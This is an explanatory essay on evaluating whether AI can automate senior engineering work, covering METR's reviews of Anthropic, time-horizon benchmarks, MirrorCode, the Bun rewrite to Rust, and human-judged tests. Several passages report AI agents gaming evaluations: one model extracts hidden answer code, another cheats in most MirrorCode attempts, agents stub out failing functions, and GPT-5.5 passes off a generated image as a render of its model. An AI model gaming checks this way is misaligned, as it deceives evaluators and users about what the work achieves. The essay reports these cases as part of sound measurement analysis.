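Readers of a company's published report can't count the projects the company left out, but a reviewer with access to its files may be able to. Such a review falls between an inside report and an outside test, because the reviewer doesn't work for the company, but the company decides what they may see and often has some say over what they may publish.

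METR's review of the automated-research section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report is a good example, partly because METR stated the terms of the review. The review began on 6 March, when Anthropic shared an unpublished document containing an internal review of the report, some results of its monitoring for acceleration, and details of its staff survey. METR also had material from an earlier review, including five passages missing from the public version of a report and answers to more than two dozen questions. The two organisations had a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could remove sensitive information or veto publication. METR could say if anything had been removed, but Anthropic removed nothing.

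A veto can cause the same problem as the 50 projects, because the public would see only the reviews that the company liked. That is less worrying here because Anthropic let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people could have noticed if none appeared, and because the published review was critical. METR wrote that on Anthropic's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed only because of other evidence, such as its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any important field of research.

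The review was also slow. METR published it on 8 May, and it applied to Opus 4.6 and weaker models, although Anthropic had described the much stronger Mythos Preview a month earlier. If a bet has a deadline, a review that takes two months could easily be about a model that has already been surpassed.

METR has worked under several other arrangements. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* studied whether AI agents might act against the companies using them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read the models' step-by-step reasoning for the study. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could decide which private evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control.

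In mid-October 2026 Anthropic went further and gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic has given up its veto over their findings but can still insist on narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what they cover. Other reviewers get less, and SecureBio, a biosecurity group, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

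| Arrangement in 2026 | What METR could see | What the company could keep out of print |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the February Risk Report | An unpublished document and answers to questions | Anything, including the whole review |
| Frontier Risk Report, four companies | Internal models, their reasoning and private evidence | Private evidence |
| November assessment of acceleration | Scores of unreleased models, research data and interviews | Any non-public information |
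| Staff inside Anthropic, from October | Most internal systems, but not customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Narrow categories of information |

None of these arrangements makes METR fully independent. The companies choose their reviewers, and Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. METR relies on donations and refuses payment for its reviews, but it accepts free use of the companies' models and needs the companies to invite it back.

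### METR's assessment of November 2026

The most thorough review of this kind so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing used in training, measures of how efficient Anthropic's methods had become, headcounts, staff surveys, counts of code changes, and figures for spending on agents. METR also interviewed about 15 people and met frequently with Anthropic's two most knowledgeable researchers on the subject.

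The central measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models' scores rose before and after October 2025 and found that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR based its overall conclusion on judgement as well as this measurement. Most of the team think Anthropic is probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They disagree among themselves, though, and would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. The often-quoted "up to 3×" is the top of this informal range.

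The unreleased models make a large difference, which anyone working from public models alone would have missed. Anthropic had interpreted the bend in its trend as a single jump, which fitted its released models. METR could add three models known only as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the single-jump explanation no longer fits well when the newer internal models are included.

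The estimate depends a good deal on the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR's possible explanations for the lower figure are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, and that other causes played a large part in late 2025. If so, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI.

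The staff surveys add little. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they gave for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered these answers very weak evidence. Using the exponents implied by Anthropic's and Greenblatt's figures, a true 12-fold productivity gain would make progress 1.6 to 2.7 times as fast, so the polls could hardly have counted against METR's estimate.

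The interviews are more relevant to Greenblatt's claim. Staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, and that its fully autonomous contributions were still minor, though they saw signs that these would soon matter more. So the assessment is good evidence that AI was speeding up research and, if anything, that it had not replaced Anthropic's researchers as of October.

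METR also lists ways its estimate could be wrong. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on vaguer work. Anthropic's early progress may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. On the other hand, some growth rates had risen again recently, and the index has sometimes understated changes in real-world impact. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as more data came in.

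Outsiders can check very little of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In his reply, which ETV Bharat reproduces, he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would provide "a roadmap for others to go faster". That is a reasonable argument for hiding the causes of the speed-up, but hiding them means the public has to rely on METR's judgement.

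METR's report deserves some belief because METR had a stated method and unusual access, and its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz. Its conclusion was also less convenient for Anthropic than the company's own public report in August. But nearly all the data came from Anthropic, which withheld a few items as too sensitive. Bot Mutiny adds that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. None of this suggests that METR was wrong that progress had sped up, but the exact figure deserves much less confidence than that finding.

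### Had Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Mowshowitz relied on METR's figure to dispute Anthropic's verdict on Mythos 5.2, which came out four days after METR's assessment. But the system card covers one model, while METR measured the company's progress across many models, up to the end of October. METR's codenames alone don't show whether Mythos 5.2 was among them.

Mowshowitz also treated the 1.9 as the speed-up of research and development, but it measures how much faster benchmark scores are growing from all causes. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra progress, AI alone would bring the pace to only about 1.7 times the old rate. This doesn't refute his objection, because Anthropic's threshold applies to the total speed-up as long as automation is plausibly a large part of the reason, which it is if METR's guess of 80% is even roughly right.

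METR's central estimate is just below the factor of 2, and its confidence interval extends well above and below it, so the measurement can't show whether Anthropic had crossed that threshold. The choice of baseline could change whether the ratio is above or below 2. METR used March 2024 to October 2025, while the threshold Anthropic was using in February 2026 referred to 2018 to 2024. If progress was faster in those earlier years, the same recent progress would give a lower ratio.

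The people who know most about the assessment don't fully agree either. Cotra, who works at METR but described the investigation as her colleagues' work, thought Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He promised a report from Anthropic "in the coming weeks" on where the company stood in relation to its policy.

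Anthropic's own estimates had been rising. Its system card for Opus 5.5 in September put the acceleration at 1.5 or more, and the one for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7. According to Infobae, METR explained that its own figure was higher than 1.7 because it included newer, unreleased models. So METR and Anthropic mostly agree on the measurements but differ on whether a company should declare that it has crossed a threshold when its best estimate is slightly below it and rising. Under a policy meant to give early warning, it probably should. For a bet, it would be fairer to wait until the whole interval was above the threshold.

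### What the law makes companies report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers the internal use of AI models as well as their release. Large developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. They must also send summaries of their assessments of those risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. The Act forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects some employees who report such dangers.

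An adjudicator would learn little from disclosures made under these rules. The Act doesn't require a company to report how much work its engineers still do. A company that had automated its senior engineers would have to discuss it only where it affected catastrophic risk, and the quarterly summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

There is no comparable federal law. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* mentions a White House agreement on independent evaluations, signed by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, but such an agreement is easier to leave than a statute. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three proposals in Congress, all of which would set up evaluations and a regulator in the Commerce Department. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced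 model, which helps less with a model the company doesn't release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

Those evaluators could solve several of METR's problems. The company could not choose them, and they would not depend on its goodwill for their next visit. If the law let them demand records, they could also insist on checks that a company wanted to drop and compare several companies using the same questions. Mowshowitz, taking up a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper, wants Congress to use its existing power to subpoena Anthropic for METR's full report.

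Giving government evaluators access to a company would not necessarily inform the public. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to regulators stationing examiners in large banks, but American bank examiners generally keep their findings confidential. Government evaluators might know for certain that AI had replaced a company's senior engineers and be unable to tell anyone who had bet on it. A law could avoid this by requiring evaluators to publish the answers to a few fixed questions, such as how many hours of human help the company's agents need per project. Competitors would learn much less from that number than from the details Anthropic removed from METR's report.

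## Outside tests scored by a program

Anyone who can buy access to a released model can test it and publish the result without the company's approval. This avoids most of the doubts about inside reports. But outsiders can't watch a model do an engineer's job, so they have to choose tasks to represent it. Many score the results with a program because it is cheap and applies the same standard to every model.

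To build such a test, researchers collect tasks whose results a program can check, and find out how long skilled people take to do them. They then put the model in a scaffold and set a budget that limits how long it may run and how much text it may read and write. When the agent stops, the scoring program applies a pass rule, such as "every test must succeed".

### How METR measures a time horizon

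METR's suite has about 230 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people from a second to more than 20 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes each task as self-contained, with clear instructions. To time most of the tasks, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to work as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. If nobody tried a task or nobody succeeded, a researcher estimates the time.

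METR runs each model on every task six to eight times and records each attempt as a pass or a fail. It then fits a curve to the results. The formula in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) is equivalent to

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time t. METR chooses h and β to match the model's results as closely as possible. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The larger β is, the faster success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

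For an early version of Mythos Preview, h is about 17.4 hours and β works out at about 0.8. The curve then gives a 91% chance of success on one-hour tasks and 80% on 3.1-hour tasks. It gives 14% when extended to tasks that take a working month (167 hours), but METR has no tasks that long to check this.

Among tasks whose length matches its 50% horizon, a model may succeed at some every time and fail at others every time. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the model again would not have helped with the tasks it always failed.

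Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the figures in METR's data file as of 6 October 2026:

| Model | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
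| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
| Mythos Preview, early version, April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

Opus 4.6 has nearly twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a slightly shorter 80% horizon. The 80% horizon matters more to a company that wants to hand over work without checking it.

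### Where the scale runs out

METR warns that its time-horizon measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only five of its tasks take a person that long, and none takes more than 30 hours. To find a model's limit, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and it is running out of them. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, the suite had 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once. Understanding AI reported that David Rein of METR has stressed how noisy the latest measurements are. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* extrapolated a horizon of 87 hours for Mythos Preview, five times METR's figure, from Anthropic's measurements of its own models on the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR's suite can do little to confirm or refute that estimate.

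In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same simple scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The horizon is 11.3 hours if METR counts cheating as failure, more than 270 hours if it counts cheating as success, and 71 hours if it discards those attempts. The interval for the last estimate runs from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures robust. In October, its data file still had no horizon for any model newer than Mythos Preview.

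The long-run trend is clearer than the latest readings. On METR's current fit, horizons double about every 129 days. If the 80% horizon grew from 3.1 hours at that rate, it would reach a working month, the project length Lifland and Jurkovic chose for their 80% standard, in about April 2028. It would reach a working year of 2,000 hours, Kokotajlo's guess for an Automated Coder, by mid-2029. Both dates fall before Greenblatt's deadline, but METR would need a new set of tasks to measure horizons that long.

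### Rebuilding whole programs

MirrorCode, a benchmark built by Epoch AI and METR, tests much longer projects. AI agents must rebuild 25 existing programs, including Unix utilities, interpreters and bioinformatics tools, without seeing their source code. An agent can run the original program with any input and study the output. It also gets the documentation and some example tests, but it has no internet access and must work out the new program's structure itself.

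Epoch scores the agent's code by copying it to a separate environment that doesn't contain the original program and running hundreds or thousands of tests. The agent solves the task only if its code produces exactly the same output as the original program on every test. The agent has never seen about a third of the tests, so it can't pass by storing a table of expected answers.

At launch, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Every model reliably rebuilt the small programs, but none rebuilt any of the largest. Failed attempts typically still passed at least 90% of the tests. Epoch thinks the leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30%. Companies have released several stronger models since the launch. Scores on Epoch's current leaderboard aren't comparable with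 the launch scores because it leaves out the small programs.

The best-known result is for gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it. Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and cost $251. Strictly speaking, it failed, because even the best AI versions of gotree missed one of the 2,001 tests. That test covers an unusual case in a rarely used command, and Epoch reasonably treats the result as near-perfect.

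Another agent worked on one of the largest programs for 19 days without human help, at a cost of $2,600, or less than $6 an hour. It presumably failed, since no model solved any of the largest programs at launch. The run is evidence that an agent can keep working for weeks, but not that it has a time horizon of weeks.

### Bun's move to Rust

Software teams have also begun to publish large AI rewrites of products that people use. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI translated Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many kinds of memory error. In May 2026, about 64 copies of Claude at a time translated the 535,496 lines in 11 days. Sumner, who created Bun, estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. The AI cost around $165,000 at list prices, while three engineer-years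 at $150 an hour would cost $900,000.

The AI had an unusually good way to check its work. Bun's tests, which make more than a million checks, are written in TypeScript, a different language from either version of Bun, so the agents could run the same tests on both. Sumner merged the Rust version after it passed every test on all six platforms.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an unreleased version of Claude Fable 5. His account is an inside report, but outsiders can check much of it because anyone can install the result. Willison (2026) found signs of the new version in his computer's copy of Claude Code. Still, Sumner's account describes one success that a company chose to publish. On a program translation test by Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 67.7% of the time and Claude Opus 5 57.5%.

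Sumner did a lot of work himself during those 11 days. He had already decided to replace the whole program at once and to keep the structure of the old code so that his team could still maintain it. He spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then tried them on three files before starting on all 1,448. Two minutes into the full run, the agents began to interfere with one another's work, and he had their instructions changed. Later, when he wanted the code to compile, the agents replaced the functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins, so he told the reviewing agents what to reject and restarted the work. Before merging, he checked that the tests were really running and compared much of the new code with the old.

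If we count all 11 days as Sumner's work, the uplift on this project was nearly 70. The AI did not replace him, and it is unclear how the project would have turned out without someone who knew Bun well enough to recognise a bad shortcut.

The tests also missed some faults. The rewrite is known to have broken 19 things that worked before. One broke because a necessary step was inside a check that Rust leaves out of released versions, so the program failed only for users. The team has fixed all 19, and the new version also fixes 128 bugs from the old one.

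### What spoils the scores

A solution can pass a test without serving the test's purpose, like the empty functions in Bun. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by the AI safety institute MIRI, reports that METR found Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of MirrorCode. To prevent cheating, Epoch uses hidden tests and a separate scoring environment. When Epoch explicitly told agents to cheat, none succeeded with the current scaffold. But an agent can still write code that passes every test and that the software's maintainers would reject.

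A model may also have seen the answers in training. MirrorCode's programs are mostly open source, so their code is probably in the training data. Epoch found that AI rebuilt several programs it showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on others it did seem to remember. So memorisation is probably not the main reason for the scores, but it may have raised them.

METR keeps about 85% of its tasks private. When it leaves out the public ones, Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the model did well on them because several involve optimisation problems, which it is good at. *How to game the METR plot* points out that a company can train on the same kinds of problem without seeing METR's tasks, and that one or two extra successes on long tasks can raise the horizon significantly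 because there are so few of them.

If the budget is too low, the score understates what the model can do. Many engineering benchmarks allow only $1 to $10 per task, even when the task would take a person weeks. In April, Epoch's agents were still making progress on harder programs when they ran out of budget, according to Axis of Ordinary's *Links for 2026-04-12* (2026). The MirrorCode leaderboard now allows each attempt seven days and 10 billion tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes).

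The human times are also a weak point. METR's professionals have never seen the code, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. An engineer who had worked on the project for years might finish a 12-hour task in three hours, so a model that matches the newcomer may still fall short of the senior engineer. METR also estimates that a fifth of its researchers' guesses at task length are wrong by more than a factor of four. The longest estimates are the most likely to be too high, which makes the strongest models look more capable than they are.

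The choice of curve also affects the horizon. METR recalculated the horizon of Opus 4.6 as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the hypothetical results were better than the real ones. Failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve flatter, and a flatter curve stays above 50% up to longer task lengths. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

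| Problem | Effect on the score | Size, where known |
|---|---|---|
| Counting cheating as success | Overstates ability | More than 270 hours instead of 11.3 for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Counting cheating as failure | Understates ability if the model could have succeeded honestly | Unknown |
| Answers in the training data | Overstates | Unknown |
| Tests that miss faults | Overstates | 19 regressions in Bun |
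| Human times from people new to the code | Overstates, compared with the project's own engineers | Unknown |
| Errors in human times | Overstates the 50% horizon and understates the 80% horizon | Perhaps 30% and 20%, very uncertain |
| A curve too sensitive to failures on easy tasks | Overstates the 50% horizon and understates the 80% horizon | Other curves lower the first by up to 35% and raise the second by up to 100% |
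| Too small a budget or a poor scaffold | Understates | Varies by task |
| Failing a project for one wrong output | Understates | 1 test in 2,001 for gotree |

Most reasonable changes to the analysis lower METR's 50% horizon estimates for recent models, though usually not below the published interval. METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the analysis.

### Work that AI can check for itself

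Greenblatt thinks the choice of tasks can change the horizon enormously. Writing for Redwood Research in April, he explained why AI does so well on tasks that are easy to verify. An agent can write a set of tests, run its program, fix what fails and repeat this for days. A bad decision rarely ruins the project, because the next round of tests will probably expose it. Companies can also train models more easily on such tasks, since a program can score each attempt.

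He estimated that the 50% horizon was about 20 times as long on easy-to-verify tasks that need few new ideas as on METR's suite, and he thought a factor well over 100 was plausible. He had previously expected a factor of about 4. On tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies, he thought the horizon was a third to a half as long as on METR's suite. Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 12 hours on METR's suite, so these ratios imply six working weeks on the easy-to-verify tasks and four to six hours on the companies' tasks.

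The required reliability also makes a large difference. Greenblatt forecast that by the end of 2026 the 50% horizon would be years or decades, but the 90% horizon only hours or days. Bun was roughly three engineer-years of work, which fits the 50% forecast, although an engineer was guiding the AI.

He had himself given AI two large software projects that he thought would take people between 3 and 30 years of work, along with an hour or two of written guidance. The agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them, but the code was poor, and he had to remind the agents of their priorities and tell them to keep going. He also asked AI to improve something in AI research that people had already optimised well. It made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress, mainly because it was bad at finding good ideas and choosing between them.

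The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR found something similar in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. A program can time each entry, but most of the easy improvements are gone, and people spend roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain. METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run. The best two were GPT-5.5, which gained about 1%, and Opus 4.8, which gained about 1.5%. AI was cheaper than human labour only for budgets below a threshold, which ranged from $0 to $3,300 depending on the model. AI does best when a task is easy to check and also needs few new ideas, and Greenblatt thinks that not much of current AI research meets both conditions.

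### From months of work to a replacement

Even if an AI finishes a project that would take an engineer three months, several other things must be true before we can conclude that it can replace the engineer.

The AI must do the whole project. It did so for gotree, apart from anything it had memorized in training. For Bun, Sumner made the plan and noticed when the agents went wrong, which is a large part of what companies pay senior engineers to do.

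The three-month estimate also has to be a fair measure of the work. Nobody timed an engineer rebuilding gotree, and the top of Epoch's estimate is more than eight times the bottom. An engineer whose company needed gotree would probably install it rather than rebuild it, since it is free. Sumner says his team would never have spent a year doing the rewrite by hand.

The AI must also succeed often enough. A 50% success rate can be very useful when tests reveal the failures, because the company can discard the failed attempts. Without such tests, someone has to check every result, which could take a senior engineer weeks on a large project.

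The weakest premise is that the project is typical of the job. In both MirrorCode and Bun, the agents could compare their version with an existing, finished program or run its tests. Senior engineers often start from a vague request and seldom have such a program to check their work against.

Finally, the job must consist only of projects. Sumner had to make two decisions that no one had set him as tasks. He chose to try the rewrite, which was probably his most important decision, although he had planned to keep Zig and enforce stricter rules for writing it. He also had to judge whether the tests were good enough to justify replacing a product with more than 22 million downloads a month.

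Testers could remove most of the doubt about authorship by using private programs, about length by timing people on them, and about reliability by running more attempts. Making the tasks typical would be much harder, because a program can score a task only after someone has decided what a correct result is.

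## Outside tests judged by people

For much of a senior engineer's work, nobody can write down the correct result in advance. Suppose a company wants its payment system to be "more reliable". One engineer might propose moving it to a new database. Another might find that a supplier causes most of the failures and suggest leaving the code alone. No program can choose between these proposals, but an experienced colleague can read both and decide which to approve.

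Human judgment is also easier to bias than a program's score, so testers have to make several decisions before they see any results. They need a rule for choosing tasks, or they may favor tasks that AI does strikingly well or badly. They have to decide who judges, because someone who will maintain the code for years is likely to be stricter than a stranger. They should hide which work is AI's, since judges may expect too much or too little of it. They also have to set the standard, because the same code can be useful, and better than what the average engineer would have written, but not yet good enough to accept.

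### Would the maintainers accept the code?

Open-source projects already have such judges. Their maintainers decide which proposed changes to merge into the shared code. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) uses them to check SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects, which a program scores by running tests on each proposed fix. (A "PR", or pull request, is a proposed change.)

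METR recruited four maintainers from three of the projects and gave them 296 AI-written fixes, covering 95 of the problems, mixed with 47 human-written fixes that the projects had originally merged. It did not tell the maintainers where any fix came from. After allowing for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions, METR found that they would have rejected roughly half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when judged by maintainers than by the tests. Some of the rejected fixes were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke something else or did not solve the problem.

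The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, even though every one had once been good enough to merge. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model whose fixes the maintainers accept 34% of the time gets a score of 50%. Without this step, the scores would penalize models for rejections that good human work also receives. The maintainers rated the average human fix as about 90% of the way to being mergeable, which suggests that they disagreed mostly about finishing touches.

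The conditions were still unequal. The AI had one attempt at each task, while human developers can usually revise their work after comments from reviewers. In the AI's favour, METR told the maintainers not to require a fix to include its own tests, although they normally would. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human fixes. METR does not present the study as a contest between AI and people, and it thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems.

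The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the finding that maintainers would reject half the fixes is out of date as an estimate of current AI ability. METR also found weak evidence that maintainers' acceptance was rising more slowly than test scores, by about 10 percentage points a year. That difference shrinks to 4 points, with a standard error of 12, if we count only models that were the best available when they came out.

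Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* notes that developers often write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works just as well. METR checked for this by showing the maintainers 31 AI fixes that had failed the tests, and found that the tests had wrongly rejected valid work on only one of 27 problems. On this benchmark, at least, the tests passed bad work much more often than they rejected good work.

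The human fixes changed about 17 lines on average. Asking whether a maintainer would merge a change of that size is a good way to test whether AI can write acceptable code in someone else's project, but it can't show whether AI would have chosen the right problem to work on or whether a hundred such changes would add up to a sensible design.

### Whole projects for paying clients

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses larger tasks. Its 240 freelance projects came mostly from professionals on Upwork, an online marketplace. Each project has a brief, the files needed for the job, and the professional's finished work. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but some took more than 100 hours or cost more than $10,000.

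Judges compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as meeting the brief equally well. The automation rate is the proportion of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues considered scoring with detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. By value, it earned $1,720 out of a possible $144,000 or so, or 1.2%, according to Scale AI, the data company that built the index with the Center for AI Safety. Less than eight months later, Claude Fable 5 reached an automation rate of 15.8%, as the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports. The results table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, from November 2026, gives 41.3% for that model, or about 99 of the 240 projects.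 Claude Opus 5.5 is at 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%.

Some of the early improvement came from better scaffolds. Scale AI found that 45.6% of the failures at launch involved work below a professional standard, while 35.7% involved incomplete or unusable files, including empty folders. A second agent that opens the files before delivery could catch many of those file problems. For the 2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety added such an agent, provided more than 30 professional programs, and allowed up to 24 hours per project. It set a budget of $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. The higher budget is not far below the $200 that the median client paid a person.

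Very little of this work resembles a senior engineer's. The index includes web apps, games and data analysis, but also jewellery design, architecture, animation and audio production. Mazeika and colleagues left out back-end development, the server software that users don't see, because judges could not easily evaluate it on a web-based platform. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) classes the index as a test of non-coding work. Greenblatt's offer concerned engineers whose work does not depend on looking at images or screens. An AI that is bad at drawing an engagement ring might still be an excellent engineer. The 2.5% in 2025 was therefore poor evidence against Greenblatt's claim, and the 41.3% is not strong evidence for it.

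The best result grew more than sixteenfold in about 13 months, on work where taste matters and which people scored at launch. That bears on the common objection that AI improves quickly only where a program can score the work. However, the professionals who had done the work supplied the briefs and files afterwards, so nothing important was missing, and the researchers removed projects that required talking to anyone. Finding out what the client really wants is a large part of senior work, so Brand and Burnham think high scores on such tests would not imply that AI could automate a whole profession.

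The human standard is also stricter than it looks. The professional's own work passes 100% of the time by definition. The freelancers also chose which past projects to sell to the researchers, and few people would offer their worst. If the researchers had given each brief to a second freelancer, the judges would surely have rejected some of that work too. Nobody knows how much, so the automation rate that would put an AI level with a typical freelancer is also unknown and could be well below 100%.

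### How far to trust the judges

Mazeika and colleagues report that their judges agreed with one another more than 94% of the time, but agreement is easy when nearly every project fails. If two judges each accepted 2.5% of projects at random, both would reject a project with probability 0.975² and both would accept it with probability 0.025², so they would agree about 95% of the time without looking at the work. If they each accepted 41.3% at random, they would agree only about 52% of the time. Agreement of 94% at today's scores would therefore be much better evidence that the judges were applying a common standard.

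An AI judge would be cheaper, but this approach has worked poorly so far. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it matched people's verdicts on four earlier agents, but it then overrated the new ones. People accepted 6.3% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the AI judge accepted 17.9%. For Opus 4.8, the figures were 8.3% and 18.8%. The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could still be useful for tracking progress.

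One of GPT-5.5's projects shows what an AI judge can miss. A client wanted a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 made a crude, misshapen model, then used an image generator to produce an attractive picture that did not come from the model. A judge had to open the model in the right software and look around to notice the mismatch. Similarly, in engineering, a reviewer who reads a confident summary of a change will reach a different verdict from one who runs the program, and a settlement panel of busy experts might be tempted to read the summary. Anyone who publishes a score should also make clear who did the judging. For Fable 5.2, Anthropic gives this information in the accompanying system card, not in the table of scores.

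### Epoch tries to automate itself

A simpler approach is to give AI tasks from your own job and see whether you would use the results. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, did this in *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026). He picked three tasks that he or his colleagues had done, spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get AI to do each one, and forecast when AI would do it well enough for him to use the output.

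| Task | What AI managed in February 2026 | Ho's forecast for an even chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild a website that lets users explore an economic model with more than 40 parameters | A working site with wrong predictions and missing features | Late 2027 |
| Write an article from supplied data, with two rounds of comments | A readable draft with so many small errors that he would rather start again | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
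| Move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites | The main text on one site, with invented footnotes | Mid-2028 |

The method is cheap, and anyone can repeat it. The judge knows the job well and has an honest reason to want the AI to succeed. But there were only three tasks, he chose them himself, he knew that AI had done the work, and another editor might have kept the article. An hour of effort is also too little to show the most AI could do. Only the website task is close to software engineering, and the footnotes task failed mainly because the AI was bad at operating a screen.

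Ho did not expect to lose his job once AI could do all three tasks. He would move on to whatever work was left, and he thought people tend to discover what that is only when they get there. For example, once AI can write good podcast questions, the hard part becomes asking a good follow-up during the conversation. Someone who defined Ho's job as the three tasks would forecast his replacement too early.

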